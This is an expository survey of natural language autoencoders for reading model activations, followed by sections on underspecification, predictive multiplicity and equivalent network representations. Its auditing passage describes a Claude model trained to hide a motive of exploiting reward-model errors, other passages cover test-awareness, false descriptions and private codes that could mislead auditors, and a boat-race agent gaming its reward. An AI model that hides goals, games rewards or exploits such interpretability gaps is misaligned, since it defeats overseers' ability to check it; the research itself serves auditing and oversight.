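Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs for three Claude models on five tasks where they could anticipate what an activation should contain. Scores rose as the FVE rose, though some gains were small, such as the increase from 83% to 86% for Claude Opus 4.6 on one classification task. A language model with access to the full text would probably do well on all five tasks, so they measure progress during training, not whether NLAs reveal anything new.

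They looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor did not depend much on exact wording. But this test cannot detect a code made of false statements. If the verbaliser always writes "cake" when the text is about dogs, the French translation is equally false and equally easy to decode.

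The steering experiments tested whether the descriptions correspond to anything the target model uses. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a rhyming couplet about a carrot. At the end of the first line, the descriptions already mentioned "rabbit", the rhyme the model would use. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, ran the reconstructor on both versions, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. About half the time, the model switched to a rhyme with "mouse" or "house".

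That result might only show that adding the concept of a mouse makes the word "mouse" more likely, but a second experiment makes this explanation less plausible. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the model usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steering with the difference made odd numbers much more common, even though the edit did not mention odd numbers.

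The researchers also used descriptions to find a mistake in the training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned that language long before the answer began, which suggested the model had linked English prompts to users' supposed native languages. The researchers then found training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

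In an auditing test, an automated investigator had to find the hidden motive of a Claude model that researchers had trained to exploit errors in reward models. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, investigators with an NLA succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the model's training data. Those without one succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. The NLA's two parts started as copies of the altered model, so their weights already contained knowledge of the motive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as the NLA drawing out this knowledge.

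Many claims in the descriptions are false. For Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were correct, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. One description of a text on Korean history named a historical source that the text did not mention. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise readers to look for themes, especially ones that recur at neighbouring words, and to check important findings by other methods.

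### Starting from false descriptions

A 2026 experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, whose results Denamganaï cites, tested how much the warm start matters. It used Anthropic's published code and changed only the descriptions that Claude wrote for the first stage. In one version, the experimenters told Claude to make every statement false. Given an advertisement for a Latin American textile workshop, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages.

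After training, another Claude model judged the claims in descriptions of 1,000 new texts.

| Warm-start descriptions | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims after warm start | Final plausible claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second stage nearly closed the gap in reconstruction but hardly corrected the false descriptions. It also made the normal descriptions less plausible. The reconstructor starts as a language model that already connects words with their usual meanings, which may be why false descriptions were harder to decode at first.

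Even in the false descriptions, Claude almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly. That word matters a great deal for reconstruction. Another version, trained only on the part of each description about the end of the text, reached an FVE of 0.67. The false statements may also have carried information, because they varied with the text in ways the reconstructor could learn, much as number sequences carried a preference for cats in subliminal learning.

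The experiment used one small model and 20,000 documents. Even its normal descriptions seem to have been much less accurate than those for Claude Opus 4.6, although the two studies judged claims differently. Yet the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE, at 0.61, so a higher FVE does not mean more accurate descriptions across models.

### What a length limit removes

In another version, the experimenters ended every warm-start description with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. The verbaliser learned to add the sentence every time, but stopped within 100 updates of the second stage. When Claude instead worked a love of Carthage into the body of the descriptions, 9% of the verbaliser's descriptions still mentioned the city after 100 updates and 0.6% after 200.

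A small example shows why the sentence disappeared while the false claims remained. In it, texts about dogs give an activation of +1, texts about cakes give −1, and both are equally common. Each description is limited to one word.

| Word for +1 | Word for −1 | Best reconstructions | FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | cakes | +1 and −1 | 1 |
| cakes | dogs | +1 and −1 | 1 |
| Carthage | Carthage | 0 and 0 | 0 |

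"Carthage" is the same for every activation, so it gives the reconstructor no information and takes the place of a word that could. The swapped words are false, but they distinguish the two activations as well as the true ones do and take up no more space. With a limit of two words, the verbaliser could write "dogs Carthage" and "cakes Carthage" and still reach an FVE of 1. Constant text therefore lowers the FVE only when it leaves too little room for informative words. In the experiment, the limit was 150 tokens per description.

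The KL penalty favours descriptions similar to those from the warm start, whether these were true or false.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a partly true description can still be wrong about what an activation does. They distinguish the part of a description that identifies an activation from the part that characterises its role. For example, a description might say that an activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it represents the model's decision to soften bad news. If the first claim is enough to reconstruct the activation, deleting the second leaves the score unchanged. If the second claim does affect the score, it does so by making the reconstruction more or less accurate, whether or not the claim is true.

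Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from a description harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, which may count against this objection. But deleting false claims related to the text also did more harm than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld reply that this is expected if the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the topic. All the deleted claims were about the text, so the test did not cover claims about the model's reasoning.

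They accept that the steering experiments show that the activations affect the model's behaviour, but not that "belief" is the right name for what the activations represent. They raise the same objection to Anthropic's results on whether models suspect that they are being tested. Anthropic reports that NLA descriptions indicated this suspicion on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark and in less than 1% of real conversations. An activation that represented only the benchmark's artificial format could produce the same difference.

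Šekrst and Geld show that the reconstruction score cannot certify claims about an activation's role, though they do not show that most such claims are false. They propose that developers test a sample of these claims by changing the activation and observing the model, report the identifying and characterising parts separately, and publish the rate of false claims among those they can check.

### Telling a true account from a similar false one

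Denamganaï compares NLAs with research on emergent communication, which studies the codes that artificial agents develop when they have to cooperate. During training, an NLA's description has to let a partner rebuild one activation. A person who uses the description to supervise a model has to decide which of several accounts is true, but the training loss involves no such comparison.

To measure the difference, Denamganaï tested published NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B on about 95 real conversations each. Each test had one true account of a conversation and up to eight false ones. In the easier version, the false accounts described other conversations. In the harder version, they were copies of the true account with one or two claims changed. A language model ranked the accounts after reading either the NLA's description or the conversation itself.

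With Qwen's descriptions, the ranking model scored 85.7% on the easier version, where chance is 50%, and 61.5% on the harder version. It still scored 56.3% there when given a description of the wrong conversation, because altered accounts can look suspicious by themselves. So the right description closed only 12% of the gap between 56.3% and a perfect score. For Gemma, the figure was about 25%. Reading the conversation itself closed more than 90% of the gap.

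Private codes, which only a model's own reconstructor could decode, do not seem to be the main reason. When Denamganaï gave Qwen's descriptions to Gemma's reconstructor, it separated true accounts from false ones about as well as Qwen's own reconstructor did. Gemma's descriptions were somewhat easier for Gemma's own reconstructor, but only when the true account kept its original wording.

A reader can check these accounts against the conversation, so an NLA would be more useful for facts that the conversation does not reveal. Denamganaï tested one such fact, whether a hint in the prompt had changed the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. Running the model without the hint showed whether it had. A linear classifier could partly detect the hint's influence from the activations, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint. Models that ranked accounts using these descriptions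 closed at most 8% of the gap. The test covered only one position in the text, so descriptions of other positions might have mentioned the hint.

The relabelling proof shows that a high reconstruction score is compatible with any level of usefulness to a reader. As Denamganaï notes, the two could still be correlated among the NLAs that training actually produces. These experiments show that two published NLAs are good at identifying conversations but poor at separating similar claims.

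### Training the target model instead

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested individual claims by changing one at a time. If a description mentions a mirror, the test replaces the mirror with another object and measures how much worse the reconstruction becomes. In the published NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims made a clear difference. The true proportion is probably higher, because the test often misses information that the activation contains. Reconstruction still worked after paraphrasing but failed when Dingeto masked the content words, so it depended more on the general topic than on specific facts.

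Dingeto found private codes in small artificial settings where the correct description was always known. All five standard training runs produced false wording that the reconstruction depended on. A second reconstructor that had not trained with the verbaliser made much less use of this wording, though it still used the true claims. Standard training can therefore produce private codes, though they explain little of the weakness Denamganaï measured in the published Qwen NLA.

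Dingeto's remedy, RECAP, changes the training of the target model. Developers choose some content in advance, such as whether certain words occur in a passage. Small linear classifiers then try to read this content directly from the activations, and their loss joins the usual one:

L = L_language + w·L_content,

where w sets the weight of the second term. Gradients from L_content also change the target model, which therefore learns to store the chosen content in a form that a linear classifier can read. No message passes between an encoder and a decoder in this part of the training, so they have no opportunity to develop a private code.

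In the artificial settings, newly trained classifiers could read all the chosen content, and new verbalisers described it correctly almost every time. Results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small language model. There, verbalisers named words that occurred in the text in 44% of cases, up from 6% without RECAP. Classifiers did better, ranking a true claim above a false one 96.5% of the time, up from 82.3% without RECAP, so Dingeto recommends using them to check the verbaliser's text.

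RECAP covers only content that developers choose before training, and adding it to a finished model requires further training. The chosen content fades within a few hundred steps of later fine-tuning unless training maintains it. RECAP also shows only what an activation stores. When Dingeto altered the chosen content in the activations, the model's behaviour barely changed, so the model may hardly use the information it stores for the classifiers.

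### Tests with known answers

NLAs can be defended as a source of hypotheses, even if the reconstruction score does not show that every claim is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the descriptions this way and test them by other means, as they did when they found the faulty translations. Šekrst and Geld consider this sound, but point out that independent checks are hardest to find for hidden goals and deception, where the tool would be most valuable. One partial remedy is to test NLAs on facts that researchers know but the target model does not state.

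In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and gave the difference to a verbaliser, whose text revealed the secret word for most of the models. Further reinforcement learning on such differences improved the results on models not used in the training. The researchers are at the University of Southern Denmark, so the evidence does not come only from Anthropic.

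Bazzani and Mossing, one of whom also worked on the original NLA paper, tested whether descriptions can reveal what a model has noticed but cannot report. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of an old book or a writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, it answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text. This is hard to explain if the descriptions are only poor summaries. However, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so a more capable model could get the information from the text.

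Their results also support part of the critics' case. All their evaluation scores improved during the first 100 updates of the second stage. After that, descriptions became less informative about a book's period and the methods behind answers to mathematics problems, although reconstruction continued to improve. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that when space is limited, information that is more useful for reconstruction can displace information useful to an auditor.

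Bazzani and Mossing also tried adding a reward for accuracy to reduce false claims. A Claude model compared each description with the text and several possible continuations, rewarding correct claims and penalising false ones. When this reward applied throughout training, the descriptions became vague. Applying it only for the last 50 updates made claims about the text substantially more accurate, with little loss on most other tests. But the Claude model could not check claims about the target model's internal state, so it neither rewarded nor penalised them.

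## Image classifiers with equal loss and different predictions

Suppose an image classifier gives the correct labels of two images probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4. Its mean cross-entropy is −½(log 0.9 + log 0.4) = 0.511. If both probabilities change to 0.6, the mean stays the same, because it depends only on their product and 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.6 × 0.6. If there are only two classes, the classifier predicts a label when its probability is above ½, so the change raises accuracy from 50% to 100%.

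Fixing the loss of each image separately rules out this trade, but predictions can still differ. Suppose there are three classes and the correct one has a probability of 0.4. The classifier is right if the other two have 0.3 each and wrong if they have 0.5 and 0.1, but the loss is 0.916 either way. This can happen only when the correct label has a probability of ½ or less, because a label with more than half is the most likely one. Fixing all the logits for an image fixes its prediction.

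### Walking along flat directions

*Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) introduces HNC, a method for exploring this freedom in a trained network. HNC changes the weights step by step while keeping a chosen quantity almost constant.

It relies on the Hessian H, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the weights. Where the gradient is zero, a small change δ to the weights changes the loss by about ½δᵀHδ. The null space of H contains every direction v with Hv = 0. Moving the weights a small distance along one of these directions leaves the loss unchanged to second order. For the regression loss ½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)², the Hessian has rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), and its null space is the line along (2, −1), the free direction found earlier.

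The basic version of HNC holds a network's outputs fixed. It works as follows:

1. Take a trained network, the anchor, and record its outputs on a set of probe inputs. The function-matching loss is half the average squared distance from these outputs, so it is zero at the start.
2. Find the flat directions. In practice, a direction counts as flat if its curvature is below a small fraction of the largest curvature, between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻³ depending on the experiment.
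3. Take a small step in a flat direction.
4. Take a few gradient steps on the function-matching loss to undo any drift in the outputs.
5. If the loss is still above a set ceiling, reject the step and try a smaller one.
6. Recompute the flat directions at the new weights from time to time, and repeat.

Steps 4 and 6 are necessary because solution sets are usually curved. In the earlier network, which multiplies its input by v and then by w and has a target product of 1, the flat direction at (1, 1) is (1, −1). A step of 0.1 along it leads to (1.1, 0.9), where the product is 0.99. One gradient step of size ½ then gives about (1.105, 0.906), where the product is 1.0001. The flat direction there is about (1.10, −0.91), so the next step follows the curve vw = 1 instead of continuing in a straight line away from it.

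The walk can be random or guided by a second objective. To follow a second objective, HNC takes its gradient and multiplies the component along each Hessian eigenvector by 1/(1 + λ/μ), where λ is the curvature and μ a threshold. Components along flat directions stay almost unchanged, while a component with λ = 99μ shrinks to 1% of its size. When Huang and colleagues left out this projection but kept the correction in step 4, a small network lost its function within a few dozen steps.

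For a network with 22 million weights, the full Hessian would occupy 1.9 petabytes. HNC needs only products of the Hessian with vectors, each of which takes about as much computation as one gradient.

### Fixing one number or 512,000

Huang and colleagues compared three walks on ViT-S/16, a vision transformer with 22 million weights trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The probe set was 512 labelled ImageNet images. One walk held all the logits fixed, one held the cross-entropy of each image fixed, and one held only the mean cross-entropy fixed.

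The losses stayed at the anchor's values, which were not the lowest possible. A trained network usually has a small gradient on its task loss, so moving along a flat direction of that loss can steadily increase it. In a memory task with a network of 4,611 weights, 300 steps in the worst such direction multiplied the loss about tenfold. One way to avoid this is to replace the task loss L with ½(L − L₀)², which has zero gradient at the start because L₀ is the starting loss.

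All three image walks moved the network's internal activity away from the anchor's. The table shows the share of probe images that kept their original top prediction in each walk, compared at equal amounts of internal change, measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Held fixed | Numbers fixed | Change of 0.2 | Change of 0.4 | Change of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All logits | 512,000 | 99.6% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
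| Loss of each image | 512 | 91.6% | 89.4% | 87.5% |
| Mean loss | 1 | 83.1% | 81.1% | 79.3% |

At a change of 0.6, about 106 of the 512 images had a new top prediction when only the mean loss was fixed, compared with about 64 when each image's loss was fixed and about four when all the logits were fixed.

On 5,000 unseen ImageNet images, the walk with fixed logits stayed within a few percentage points of the anchor's accuracy. The other two walks lost far more accuracy, but which of them lost more was not consistent. The mean-loss walk changed the network less for the same internal change, so fewer of its new errors carried over to other images.

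Small changes in weights were enough. In separate walks that held the logits fixed on 512 photographs of places, the weights moved by only 1.3% of their norm. ImageNet accuracy fell by less than one point, although no ImageNet images constrained the walks. On individual images, the resulting networks agreed with the anchor about as often as, and usually more often than, networks made by repeating the anchor's last stage of training with a different random seed. Agreement was lower on drawings and sketches. In walks that used another measure of internal change, it fell from about 85% on ordinary ImageNet photographs to about 60% on sketches.

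HNC can also hold a reward fixed. In a simulated boat race, an agent earns points whenever it enters certain tiles clockwise, but its designers want it to go round the track. Huang and colleagues trained ten agents by rewarding progress round the track, and all ten followed it. They then changed each agent's behaviour as much as possible while preserving its points. Three agents ended up stepping on and off a single tile, making no progress.

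### Retraining with another random seed

HNC is designed to find different predictions, but ordinary retraining can also produce them. A training run depends on random seeds, numbers that determine choices such as the initial weights and the order of the data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) reran whole training pipelines with different seeds to study underspecification. A pipeline is underspecified when it can produce different models that score about the same on the usual validation data.

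A simple model of epidemics shows how parameters that fit the same data equally well can give different predictions. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. The values β = 0.3 and D = 10 give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so do β = 0.7 and D = 2. With the first pair of values, about 30% of the population is infectious at the peak, and with the second, about 4.5%.

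In their main image experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger model, from the same pretrained weights. They then ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe behaviour the usual test set does not cover. Some used distorted ImageNet photographs, and another, ObjectNet, used photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

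| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The large differences between copies on pixelated images indicate underspecification. The drop in average accuracy could have another cause, such as training data in which a misleading clue helps predict the label, but every copy should then fail in much the same way. Accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict which copies would do well on distorted ones.

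D'Amour and colleagues also pretrained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to work out which person a pronoun refers to. Accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%. They measured how much the pronoun's gender affected each model's answers for different professions. The correlation between this effect and the share of women in those professions ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

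In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 and split the test images into two halves. The quarter of networks that scored best on one half were only 0.02 percentage points more accurate than average on the other. A seed that scores well therefore mostly happens to suit the particular test images, and accuracy on new images from the same distribution hardly varies between seeds. Jordan found that accuracy does vary between seeds when the test images come from a different distribution, which agrees with the stress tests.

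### Disagreement about individual cases

Of Jordan's networks, 36.2% classified one test image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two results were independent, 22.0% of networks would be expected to get both right, and 21.8% did. Each network gets a different selection of the difficult images right, but the total number correct hardly changes from one network to the next.

Predictive multiplicity means that equally accurate models disagree on individual cases. Two classifiers that are each right on eight of ten images may disagree on none of them or on as many as four. In medicine or lending, the choice between such models can decide what happens to a person. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier work that calls this a "crisis of justifiability", because a rejected applicant can point to an equally accurate model that would have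 approved the loan.

In practice, models count as equally accurate if their accuracies match within some tolerance, and the models that qualify form a Rashomon set. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) notes that the right tolerance depends on the application. A common measure of disagreement is ambiguity, the share of test cases on which at least two models in the set make different predictions.

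In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained groups of 100 small image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy was about 86%, with a standard deviation of at most half a percentage point within a group, but ambiguity reached about 50%. On Fashion-MNIST, an easier set of clothing images, accuracy was about 93% and ambiguity was typically below 20%.

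Ambiguity can be high even if any two models rarely disagree. If each of 100 models independently has a 2% chance of giving an unusual answer for an image, two given models disagree on about 4% of images, but at least one of the 100 differs from the rest on about 87%. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiments, pairs of ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 16.0% of ordinary ImageNet images, and pairs of BiT copies on 6.4%.

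Apicella and colleagues also varied one source of randomness at a time. On tabular data, changing the initial weights produced more disagreement than changing the order of the data or the pattern of dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. On images, the amount of disagreement varied much less among the three sources. The researchers used different architectures for the two kinds of data, so it's unclear whether the data or the architecture caused this contrast.

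### Other evidence from 2025 and 2026

The effect of the seed depends strongly on the model and the measure. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) fine-tuned four models for chest X-rays with three further seeds and scored them by AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. The standard deviation of the AUROC was at most 0.001 for two models and 0.006 for a third. The fourth, CheXWorld, averaged 0.579, compared with 0.616 for the original seed. A stable average score doesn't show that predictions for individual patients are stable.

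Properties that training does not measure directly can vary far more than accuracy. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examined robustness certificates, which are proofs that small changes to an input can't change the prediction. Across ten seeds, certified robustness had a standard deviation of 28.8% and a gap of 83% between best and worst. For comparison, the paper cites a standard deviation of 0.1% and a gap of 0.5% for the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-50 across 50 seeds.

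Larger models may depend less on the seed. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of language models trained from different seeds. The models first became more alike, then diverged sharply. Larger models slowly converged again, but smaller ones never did. Even in the larger models, agreement was better for frequent words than for rare ones.

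Fine-tuning can bring back some of the variation. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) fine-tuned language models with five seeds and reported a variance of 12.83 in accuracy on COPA, a causal reasoning test, which is a standard deviation of about 3.6 percentage points. No seed was consistently better across tasks.

### What the remedies can fix

Adding constraints directly reduces how much predictions can vary at the same loss, as the three ViT-S walks showed. A larger probe set also helped Huang and colleagues preserve accuracy on unseen images, though computation grew in proportion to the set's size. But matching the anchor's logits preserves its mistakes along with its correct answers, and it doesn't determine predictions on kinds of images missing from the probe set.

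Group fairness requirements can make decisions about individuals more arbitrary, according to research cited in *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026). Adding a requirement can't enlarge an exact solution set, but it can enlarge a Rashomon set, which contains every model within a chosen tolerance of the best available accuracy. If a fairness requirement lowers the best accuracy from 90% to 85%, a tolerance of one point admits fair models with at least 84% accuracy. There may be more of these than there were models, fair or not, with at least 89%.

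Stress tests can reveal differences that ordinary test data miss, and developers can reject the models that fail. For example, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect eye disease that differed only in their initial weights for fine-tuning. The models' scores varied more on images from a new type of camera than on the standard test set. A clinic that uses such a camera should therefore test the model it plans to install. However, a stress test covers only the conditions its designers thought of, and in the ImageNet experiment, success on one kind of distortion did not reliably predict success on another.

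**Ensembles** combine several models by voting or by averaging their probabilities, so the result depends less on any one seed. Apicella and colleagues recommend ensembles and advise developers to treat cases with substantial disagreement as uncertain. A few models may be enough to find these cases. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), small sets of models gave estimates of disagreement close to those from about 2 million models, provided the sets covered the important sources of variation.

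Voting among models does not correct errors they all share. If every model recognises birds by the trees behind them, they may all mislabel a bird in a city street, and their agreement will make the wrong label look certain. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* describes corrections that reduce disagreement between models with some loss of accuracy, but the resulting agreement doesn't show which answer was right either.

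Disagreement between models can sometimes be useful. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) points out that deliberate randomness can prevent the same people from being rejected everywhere, as could happen if every lender used the same model. Recording the seed lets developers reproduce a decision, but the choice of seed is still arbitrary.

**Training diverse models and choosing among them** can find solutions that ordinary retraining misses. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, train several models together and penalise them for responding to the same features. For each image, they compute the gradient of each model's output with respect to the pixels and penalise the squared cosine of the angle between two models' gradients. Suppose an image had only two features, shape and background. The penalty would be 0 for models with gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1),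 and ½ for models with gradients (1, 0) and (1, 1).

Two models could also satisfy this penalty by responding to pixel changes that never occur in real photographs, while still making identical predictions on every real image. A second penalty therefore encourages each model to respond to realistic changes.

The resulting models can have similar accuracy on the original data, so accuracy on that data cannot identify the best model for new conditions. Teney and colleagues conclude that choosing a model requires other information, such as expert knowledge or test images from a different setting. For a bird classifier, those images could be labelled photographs of birds in city streets.

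## Equal outputs from different internal representations

Networks with different weights can compute the same function but have different hidden values. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight w₁ to get a hidden value, then multiplies the hidden value by w₂ to get its output, and it fits the training data only when w₁w₂ = 6. The weights (2, 3), (1, 6) and (−2, −3) give the same output for every input, but their hidden values for an input of 1 are 2, 1 and −2.

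With more hidden units, the weights become matrices and the network computes W₂W₁x. The hidden vector h = W₁x is its internal representation of the input x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden vector to Qh but not the output, because

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁) = W₂W₁.

Such a change can alter which inputs have similar internal representations. In this example, Q divides the first coordinate by 10 and multiplies the second by 10.

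| Input | Hidden vector before | Hidden vector after |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | (10, 1) | (1, 10) |
| Wolf | (10, −1) | (1, −10) |
| Trout | (−10, 1) | (−1, 10) |

Before the change, the network's representation of the dog is at distance 2 from that of the wolf and 20 from that of the trout. Afterwards, it is at distance 20 from the wolf and 2 from the trout, but the network's outputs are the same.

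### Symmetries of nonlinear networks

Activation functions rule out most of these changes. If the hidden unit in the first example is a ReLU, (2, 3) and (1, 6) still give the same function, but (−2, −3) gives zero for every positive input. A ReLU network's function stays the same if we multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number (*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, 2026).

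The reordering of hidden units mentioned earlier works with any activation function that treats every unit alike. Zhao and colleagues also list activations that allow any rotation of the hidden vector, because they rescale the whole vector according to its length. In transformers, according to *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025), the units of each feedforward layer can be reordered independently of the other layers. Basic attention layers also allow joint rotations of the query and key vectors, because they compare tokens only through the inner products of these vectors.

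### When the function determines the representation

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) describes every best-fitting solution of a two-layer linear network trained with squared error, assuming the hidden layer is wide enough not to be a bottleneck. It divides these solutions into nested or overlapping families. The last column of the table refers to the matrix of inner products between the hidden vectors of every pair of training inputs, which neuroscientists call a representational similarity matrix.

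| Family | Condition besides fitting the data | Similarity matrix |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | None | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | Smallest norm of the product W₂W₁ | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation norm | Smallest ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², where X holds the training inputs | Fixed by the data |
| Minimum weight norm | Smallest ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Fixed by the data |

In the last two families, the hidden vectors can still rotate or reflect together, which preserves their inner products. Braun and colleagues showed how little the first two families constrain the hidden vectors by choosing a solution in which the vectors for items in a hierarchy formed the outline of an elephant. The network still placed every item correctly in the hierarchy.

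The two minimum-norm conditions generally lead to different representations. Suppose the only training input is 2 and its target is 12, so that w₁w₂ = 6 again. The weight norm is smallest when w₁ and w₂ are both √6, which gives a hidden value of about 4.90. The representation norm is smallest when the hidden value, 2w₁, and w₂ are both √12, or about 3.46. In either case, both weights can instead be negative. The two conditions give the same solutions if the inputs are whitened, meaning that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

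Predictions depend only on the product W₂W₁, so these families perform no better on new data than other solutions with the same product. They are also no more robust to noisy inputs. If noise of variance s² is added to an input of 1, the expected squared error is 36s² for every solution, including (2, 3) and (1, 6). Noise in the weights, however, affects some solutions more than others. If both weights receive independent noise of small variance s², the error is approximately s²(w₁² + w₂²), which is 13s² for (2, 3), 37s² for (1, 6) and 12s² for (√6, √6). Braun and colleagues prove that, with noise suitably scaled in each layer, only the solutions with minimum representation norm are the most robust to noisy weights.

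Their analysis covers all solutions, regardless of how training reaches them. The starting point can still determine which family training reaches. In the two-weight network, gradient flow keeps w₂² − w₁² constant, as in the earlier example with a shared weight. Training from small positive weights therefore ends close to (√6, √6), but training from (0, 5) ends near (1.17, 5.13).

### Comparing networks and brains

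Researchers often use linear regression to predict recorded brain activity from a model's hidden vectors, as a test of whether the model works like a brain. Braun and colleagues simulated such comparisons between linear networks. How well one network predicted another depended more on their solution families than on whether they computed the same function. Hidden vectors in the least-squares family also carry information irrelevant to the task, so they can predict a minimum-norm network's hidden vectors well, but the reverse prediction is poor.

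Correlations between similarity matrices were stable only when both networks had minimum-norm solutions. Otherwise they rose and fell as the researchers moved a network through its solution set, though its function stayed the same. A decoder trained on the initial hidden vectors also soon failed. Neuroscientists have observed similar drift in animals, whose neural response to a stimulus can change while their behaviour stays stable. The simulations show that such drift can occur without any change in function, but they don't show that this happens in brains.

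Nonlinear networks have some of the same freedom. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on handwritten digits, then rearranged its hidden activity for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants. The network still predicted the same label for every training image, although the probabilities behind the labels could change. They also made changes that preserve the outputs exactly, such as rescaling units, duplicating them, or adding units with no outgoing weights. These changes made the network more sensitive to noise in its weights. Duplication increased this sensitivity the least because the noise in the copies partly averages out.

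### Language models with identical predictions

For language models, identical outputs constrain the last hidden layer much more tightly. The logit for token y after a text x is again h(x)·e_y, where h(x) is the final hidden state and e_y is the output embedding. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged, so we can choose a reference token 0 and work with the differences e_y − e₀. A model satisfies the diversity condition if both its hidden states and these differences span the full d-dimensional representation space.

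*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) restates an earlier theorem about two models that have the same d and give the same next-token probabilities for every text. If one of them satisfies the diversity condition, then h(x) = Mh′(x) for a single invertible matrix M, where the prime marks the second model.

1. Equal probabilities imply equal differences between logits, so h(x)·(e_y − e₀) = h′(x)·(e′_y − e′₀) for every text and token.
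2. Choose d tokens for which the vectors e_y − e₀ are linearly independent, and make these vectors the rows of a matrix L. With L′ for the same tokens in the second model, Lh(x) = L′h′(x), so h(x) = L⁻¹L′h′(x).
3. The hidden states h(x) span all d dimensions, so the matrix M = L⁻¹L′ must have rank d and is therefore invertible.

The theorem does not guarantee that distances or nearest neighbours are preserved, because M can be the matrix that moved the dog from near the wolf to near the trout.

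The diversity condition requires more tokens than dimensions, which most language models have. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions. The condition can still fail, for instance if d = 2 and the differences e_y − e₀ all lie along the first coordinate. The second coordinate of the hidden state then has no effect on any probability. Hidden states of (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 0) for three texts give the same predictions as (−1, 100), (0, −7) and (1, 3), although no linear map turns the first three into the second three.

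Marconato and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map still relates the parts of the hidden states that affect the predictions, even if the two models have different numbers of dimensions. The remaining parts can differ arbitrarily. Some linear properties therefore hold in all models with the same predictions or in none. For example, suppose a linear function of a text's hidden state gives the log-odds of "yes" over "no" when the text is followed by the question "Is the text written in English?" If that function uses only the part that affects predictions, every model with the same predictions has a similar function.

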